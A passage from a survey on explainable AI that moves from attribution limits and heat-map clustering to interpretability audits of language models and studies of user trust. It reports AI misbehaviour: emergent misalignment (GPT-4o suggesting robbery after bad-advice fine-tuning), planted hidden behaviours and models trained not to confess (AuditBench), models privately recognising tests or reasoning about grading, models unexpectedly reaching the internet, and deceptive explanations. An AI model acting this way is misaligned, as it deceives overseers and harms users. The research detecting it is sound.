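Better software would not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

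The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether its output changes when somebody slightly alters the pixels of a watermark. Suppose a user tries to answer from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a feature that has no effect, both measured on the least favourable model. The theorem states that

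$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves one half on each, so attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. By completeness, the feature's score must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Behaviour near 2 |
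|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rising |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flat |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B responds to a small change in the input. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores, because they differ at the baseline.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a range of behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

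The result describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost all of them. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less relevant to debugging than they seem, because the tests covered individual pixels, whereas a person reading a heat map looks for patches such as a tag.

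The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions do describe linear models correctly, and the gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a developer can alter the feature many times and run the model each time. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, and a dependence counts as real if the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Then $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real dependence with a probability of at least

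$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give 92 per cent. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for the ten pixels of a small watermark. A computer can run that many, but somebody must first choose which ten pixels to vary, and to do that they must already suspect a flaw.

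### Clustering the heat maps

One way to find a suspicion is to compare thousands of heat maps automatically. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method for this SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
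4. Rank the classes by how clearly their maps fall into separate groups, and have a person look at the most distinct ones.

The third and fourth steps use a matrix $W$ in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links, the number of zero eigenvalues of $D-W$ equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so a handful of eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump suggests distinct groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $D-W$ to compare classes of different sizes.

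They had already inspected heat maps from all 20 classes of the photograph collection by hand and noticed nothing odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy then showed unusually large jumps for the neural network's aeroplane maps. In one small group, the maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the pictures. These were the filled-in borders mentioned earlier, which the researchers' software had made by copying pixels from the edge of each photograph.

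To confirm the flaw, the researchers filled the borders with mirror images, random colours or random noise instead. All three lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. In photographs of other things, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network did not depend mainly on the borders, but it might often have reported aeroplanes when a camera pointed at an empty sky.

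SpRAy also flagged the boat class. The older Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them and counted the boats themselves as evidence against the class.

These were real discoveries because nobody had planted the flaws, but that also means nobody can say how many others SpRAy missed. SpRAy compares maps by location, so it should work best when a flaw affects only some of the images in a class and appears in similar places. If every horse photograph had carried the same tag in the same corner, there might have been no separate group to notice. A person also has to interpret the clusters, so *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes this approach as only partly automated.

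### Newer ways to search

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the earlier finding about images without the signal and looks for ways around it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the training images of a network that had to recognise sheep. Ordinary attributions for a test image without the patch could not reveal it, so the paper instead scored the pixels of the training images that had influenced the answer. When more training images contained the patch, the network made more mistakes on sheep and the patch scored higher. This method doesn't need a test image with the patch, but somebody still has to notice the patch and realise that it should not matter.

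TCAV is limited in a different way, because a developer has to supply the concepts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) examines whether software can extract concepts from a trained network without labels and propose the ones most likely to be spurious. Each proposed concept comes with a direction in the network's internal numbers, which a developer could use to edit the concept out. The developer still has to test whether the concept is spurious.

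### Why the real cases succeeded

In the real cases, the images that researchers examined usually contained the misleading signal. The horse tags, for example, also appeared in the test photographs. This kept held-out accuracy high, but it also means that a developer who looks at heat maps will see the tag in some of them. Attributions cannot help when no available image contains the signal, but that applies mainly to data from another source, where the model's accuracy may fall and reveal that something is wrong.

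Most of the flaws were also easy to recognise once somebody looked. Message headers, printed tags and the markers on COVID-19 X-rays are distinct objects obviously unrelated to the task. Blurring and changes of hue have no distinct outline, and the planted-flaw experiments suggest that heat maps often miss them. Exceptions include the background noise that Kauffmann and colleagues found in a detector of manufacturing defects.

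The participants in the experiments also differed from the researchers in the real cases. The participants rated models from a few explanations and could not investigate further. The researchers were specialists who could edit the images and test their suspicions, so a false alarm wasted only some of their time. Some also started with useful knowledge. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, already knew that the positive and negative X-rays came from different places.

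This evidence doesn't show how often attributions reveal unsuspected flaws, because researchers seldom publish heat maps in which they found nothing. Still, a strange heat map deserves a follow-up test, while a normal-looking one is weak evidence that a model is sound. To find out how weak, Zhou and colleagues suggest that before examining the real model, developers train another one that is certain to rely on a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it. A method that misses a planted watermark is unlikely to find a real one, but passing the test shows only that a method can detect the kind of flaw the developers thought to plant.

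## Debugging language models through their internal features

Most of the flaws described so far were in classifiers, which give one answer per input. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written, so an attribution method has to score all the earlier tokens again for each new one. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer require about 625,000 scores.

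Scoring each word of a prompt by its influence on the answer may not reveal the cause of a fault, because the cause may not be in the prompt. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank. The words "money" and "quick" would probably score highest, but they might also do so for a sound model that suggested freelance work. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons language models give are often unreliable.

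### What developers examine instead

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The smallest unit researchers usually examine is a neuron. For each token, a neuron produces a single number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. To find out what a neuron does, a developer collects the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which words its fixed list makes more likely. The developer then switches the neuron off to test whether the output depends on it.

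Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature here is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for a single concept. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, which Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe for readers in the finance industry. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

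$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=W_{\text{dec}}h,\qquad L=\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $L$, whose first term penalises poor reconstruction and whose second term penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "references to London". The label is a hypothesis that developers can test by steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

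A list of active features doesn't show how they lead to an answer, so developers trace a graph backwards from the output. They use gradients to estimate how much each neuron or feature contributed to a chosen token, then how much earlier ones contributed to those, and discard the small contributions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such graphs from neurons. To answer one of their example questions, the model must get from a city to its state, then to that state's capital. A graph for a wrong answer could show which step failed.

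Developers can also score training examples by how much each one contributed to an output. One way is to compare gradients. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a training example $z$, and $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability it gives to an unwanted answer $y$, the score is

$$s(z,y)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y).$$

A positive score means that a small training step on $z$ would also make $y$ more likely. The highest-scoring examples are candidates for removal, but confirming that they were the cause requires retraining the model without them.

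### Broadly bad behaviour after narrow training

Wang and colleagues were studying a fault that other researchers had discovered by testing GPT-4o's answers and had named emergent misalignment. The fault appeared after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised data set. When that data set contained insecure computer code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

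To find out how general the effect was, Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and correct ones did not. They then looked for the cause in four steps:

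1. They recorded the model's features on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these, looking for features that made the original model malicious when added and the fine-tuned models less so when subtracted. They kept the ten strongest.
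4. They read the passages that activated these ten features most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters are likely to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice strengthens its imitation of them, including their other behaviour.

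Steering shows that this is more than a correlation, and later work supports the finding. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and compared its interventions with matched random ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified by hand the features that had changed most in several fine-tuned models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had grown stronger in all of them, while features for refusals and empathetic language had weakened. But most of the changed features concerned things like conversation structure, so a developer who didn't already suspect what was wrong would have had to pick the relevant ones from a long list.

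Simpler methods could have done part of this work. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for incorrect responses. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", so someone reading it could have formed the same hypothesis. Checking the training data would have revealed the obviously incorrect advice, but perhaps not the subtly incorrect advice, which misaligned the model slightly more. Fine-tuning also repaired the insecure-code model without using features. After 35 short steps on secure code, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and after the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5 per cent were.

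The features were most useful as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions but showed more deception in other tests.

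Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch only because they had already studied misaligned models. When they ranked the features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. They don't know how well they could have picked out the causes from that list without a known fault to steer towards. They also call their case relatively straightforward, because the behaviour was easy to reproduce and the fine-tuning was brief.

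### A comparison on planted faults

An auditor usually has to find out what is wrong with a model before looking for the cause. In 2025, Anthropic simulated such an audit by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking teams who did not know the objective to discover it. Their methods included examining the model's learned features, questioning the model and searching its training data. The exercise showed that such an audit was possible, but testing one model is not enough to establish which method works best.

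In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

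The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it received one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
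| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They make the target model write something other than a normal reply, such as a continuation of raw text, and use an auxiliary model to generate many varied prompts. Two of these techniques had already appeared in Anthropic's 2025 exercise.

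Internal tools helped mainly on the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. For models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target.

This is the best available comparison with ordinary testing, and it is unfavourable to learned features. However, it did not use the method that had worked for Wang and colleagues, which compared the model before and after the harmful training. The investigator instead saw which features were active on 50 general prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without improving the audit, because the investigator seldom used it, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A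 more capable investigator might have done better.

### Putting activations into words

One response to the difficulty of reading features is to translate activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model for this purpose at Anthropic. The first copy, $V$, turns an activation $a$ into a short description, and the second, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the error

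$$\lVert a-R(V(a))\rVert^2 .$$

If the second copy can rebuild the activation, the description must contain much of the same information.

Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without saying so in its answer. This matters because a model may behave better in a test than in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. They also gave the descriptions to automated investigators of a deliberately misaligned model. These investigators did better than ones using other methods, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data.

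Comparing a model with its earlier version also helps with debugging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and generated a description of the difference in words. For most of the models, this description revealed the secret word.

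A description can be wrong and still pass the reconstruction test. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), researchers trained pairs of models on artificial data with known correct descriptions. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information needed to rebuild the activation. Initial training may also influence the descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both copies first learn from Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, so a fluent description might reflect what such a summary would usually contain. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are an old problem, and sentences are probably more persuasive than a heat map.

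### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to describe. In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, developers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

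Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), rejects this explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the insides of AI models, and examined Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90 per cent of the poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. A seemingly arbitrary mixture is often a concept that branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

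Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a smaller Llama model that is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with religion, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judge neurons by such effects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

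Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in most of a larger Qwen model's neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A developer therefore needs software to select the few neurons worth reading. These counts do not refute Cammarata's estimate, which concerns what each neuron does.

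Neurons are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder takes extra training and only approximates the model's activations. Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with learned features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

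### Use in companies

AI developers now use some of these tools in their regular work. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of activations are common in pre-release audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) attributes this partly to the need to investigate real incidents.

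Investigators still rely heavily on ordinary searches to find those incidents. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity tests in which its models had unexpectedly reached the open internet. A transcript records what a model did, and tools that examine its internal features can then help investigators work out why.

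Internal tools may become more useful relative to transcripts as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers would then learn less from transcripts, though this alone wouldn't make the internal tools more accurate.

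Outside the AI companies, there is less evidence of routine use. In 2025, Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, wrote that methods of this kind were not yet widely adopted. A year later they proposed a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software, for example to place a trade. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in a second paper titled *Beyond the Black Box*, describe how it would check each step before the agent acts:

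1. Average the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, at several layers.
2. Convert them into features with sparse autoencoders.
3. Use one simple classifier to predict whether the step requires a tool, and another to rate the risk of the action as low, medium or high.
4. Allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

For instance, the monitor could trigger a review if the features indicate that the agent needs current market data but is about to answer without looking it up. Tatsat and Shater tested the classifiers on public data with two open models, not on the bank's own agents.

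Tatsat and Shater also tested a simpler baseline, a classifier that reads the raw activations without a sparse autoencoder, and it predicted the need for a tool more accurately. They still prefer features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. To check which features mattered, they set some to zero and reran the classifier that reads them. They acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on but not what caused the agent's action. To learn the cause, they would have to change the features inside the model while it runs, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona.

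## Whether explanations lead users to trust a model for good reason

A developer who sees a strange attribution can edit the input, run the model again and search the training data. A user, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis, usually has one case and one prediction to accept or reject. An explanation helps this user if it makes that decision more accurate.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. Trust is the user's belief that the model will perform well. Reliance is the extent to which the user follows the model's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, and showing users an explanation does not change it.

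Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, and explanations tend to raise the scores. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested rules, pictures and text as explanations of an optimisation program, and participants reported more trust with every format. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance instead. Only counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values for a feature, rather than a single value, significantly increased it. When the researchers hid key features, participants followed the AI in most cases whether or not they saw an explanation. Neither result shows whether the participants were right to trust the AI.

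Ribeiro and colleagues' distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model also matters here, because any model, good or bad, can be right or wrong about a particular patient. Their test with huskies and wolves concerned trust in a model, whereas most of the experiments below concern trust in single predictions.

Appropriate reliance usually means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this definition until the outcome is known. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the model predicts that both will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the model was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although the lender could not have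 told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to define reliance as appropriate when users follow the model in cases where they can expect it to do better than they would. That definition judges users more fairly, but experimenters know the right answers, so most count the errors users accept.

### How accuracy can rise while users catch fewer errors

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either accepts it or chooses the opposite.

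| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| User's correct decisions, of 100 | 70 | 76 |

With explanations, the user accepts 88 answers instead of 70 and makes six more correct decisions. This would look like a success in a study that reported only acceptance and accuracy. But she now catches only 4 of the model's errors instead of 10, and she would still do better by accepting every answer, which would make 80 of her decisions correct.

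The explanations don't make the user better at choosing which answers to reject. A third of her rejections are justified both without explanations (10 of 30) and with them (4 of 12). Her score rises only because she overrules the model less often. To beat the model, she would have to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

Whether this change in her behaviour helps depends on the model. If the model is right with probability $a$, and she accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, her accuracy is

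$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w).$$

The explanations raise $r$ from 0.75 to 0.90 and $w$ from 0.50 to 0.80. She gains $0.15a$ and loses $0.30(1-a)$, so her score rises only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the model relied on a shortcut and is right in only 50 of 100 cases at a new hospital, and her habits stay the same, explanations lower her score there from 62.5 to 55.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looks at earlier experiments in which people became more accurate with a model that explained its predictions. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. In every study the paper lists, people would have done better to leave the decision to the model. Such results cannot show whether explanations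 helped people judge the model's advice or merely persuaded them to accept more of it.

### Models that people can read

If unfaithful explanations are to blame, a model that people can read directly should do better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature.

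Some participants saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but all but one of the apartments they chose got the same rounded price from both versions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

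In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Following it would have helped, because everyone's estimates were less accurate on average than the model's. People who saw the short formula reported more confidence in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

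The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because its formula counts bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. The more worrying result was that people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction $m$:

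$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate and $u_2$ the final one. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and 1 means that the person adopted its price. The short formula did not significantly increase this weight. This time, people who saw a formula were also no worse at correcting the model's mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. As before, participants who weren't warned did worse if they saw the formula, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

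The participants were lay people using one simple model, and experts might read a formula differently. The explanation was completely faithful to the model, so unfaithfulness cannot account for the result. The formula did help the researchers, who could tell from the large amount it added for each bathroom which apartments would make the model fail. They had time to look for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

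### People and models of similar accuracy

If a model is much more accurate than its users, they do well by accepting all its answers, so an experiment can hardly detect good judgement. Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the model was about as accurate as they were. In the first two, people decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. In pilot studies, people had scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews, 85 per cent on the book reviews and 67 per cent on the test questions.

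One group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. The explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases highlighted by one of the researchers for the reviews, and short written arguments for the test questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and more for a high total, which they could not reach on the reviews by always agreeing with the model.

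People and models working together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the model's answer and confidence made no statistically significant difference on any of them. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time without help, 89 per cent with the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer.

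The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and, on the beer reviews and test questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped by about 5 per cent even when the model was wrong. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to be careful.

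They also tried highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers when the model's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain predictions but did not improve their final accuracy. Someone who rejects one of several answers still has to find the right one. Replacing LIME's highlights with a researcher's did not significantly help either, so better attributions alone would probably not have changed the result.

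### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might use explanations better than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

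The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
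|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps should have aroused suspicion because they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis.

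Clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2.3 points better with the biased models than clinicians who did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have made things slightly worse or helped noticeably. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm the biased models did. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 1.5 points better, but this could also be chance because the intervals for the two groups overlap widely.

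The clinicians were judging written cases, not treating patients, and each saw only three biased predictions, which may have been too few to reveal a pattern. But a doctor who has just started using a model has also seen few of its predictions. The study is relevant because US regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a protection against a model's errors.

Other medical studies offer little evidence that heat maps improve on the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without help, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies (15.7 per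 cent) as having a low risk of bias.

Studies that use only correct advice cannot show whether explanations lead users to trust a model for good reason. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. In the worked example, this would be like counting how many of the 80 right answers the user accepts and leaving out the 20 wrong ones, so an explanation that made users accept every answer would get a perfect score.

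### Empty and misleading explanations

Researchers can test whether people respond to an explanation's content by removing that content. Psychologists call what remains a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with placebic explanations. In one, they increased a system's perceived trustworthiness as much as real explanations did. The difference appears when researchers measure what people can do. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after real explanations than after empty ones.

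*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested how bad explanations affect beliefs about health. In the study, 300 people rated how sure they were that ten statements were true, on a scale from −10 to 10, then saw an AI's verdict on each and could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, another also saw irrelevant, vague or contradictory reasons, and a third also saw plausible reasons written by ChatGPT.

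Averaged over the ten statements, 58 per cent of people moved towards the verdict when it came without reasons, 60 per cent when the reasons were bad and 69 per cent when they were plausible. Bad reasons had about the same effect as no reasons, even though many participants complained about them. Because the verdict alone had most of the influence, Sergeeva and colleagues recommend that every such study include a group that sees no explanation.

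When the AI's verdict was wrong, plausible reasons misled participants more than bad reasons or no reasons did. The AI was wrong about five statements, and participants' average opinion was right on three of them before they saw its verdicts. The verdict alone reversed the average opinion on none of these three, the verdict with bad reasons reversed it on one, and the verdict with plausible reasons reversed it on all three. How much participants said they trusted the AI was only weakly related to how far they changed their minds, especially when the reasons were plausible, so a person can distrust an AI and still find one of its arguments convincing.

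In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a wrong label from the effect of a misleading reason. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because" for both true and false statements. 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing the AI's feedback.

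For news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less susceptible. Participants resisted explanations of false headlines more when the reason did not logically support the conclusion, so they paid at least some attention to the content.

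The researchers had selected GPT-3's better explanations, so the experiment does not show how often a model misleads people by accident. Most people also could not check the statements on the spot. Current models write far better than GPT-3, which probably makes their wrong explanations harder to recognise.

### When an explanation makes checking easy

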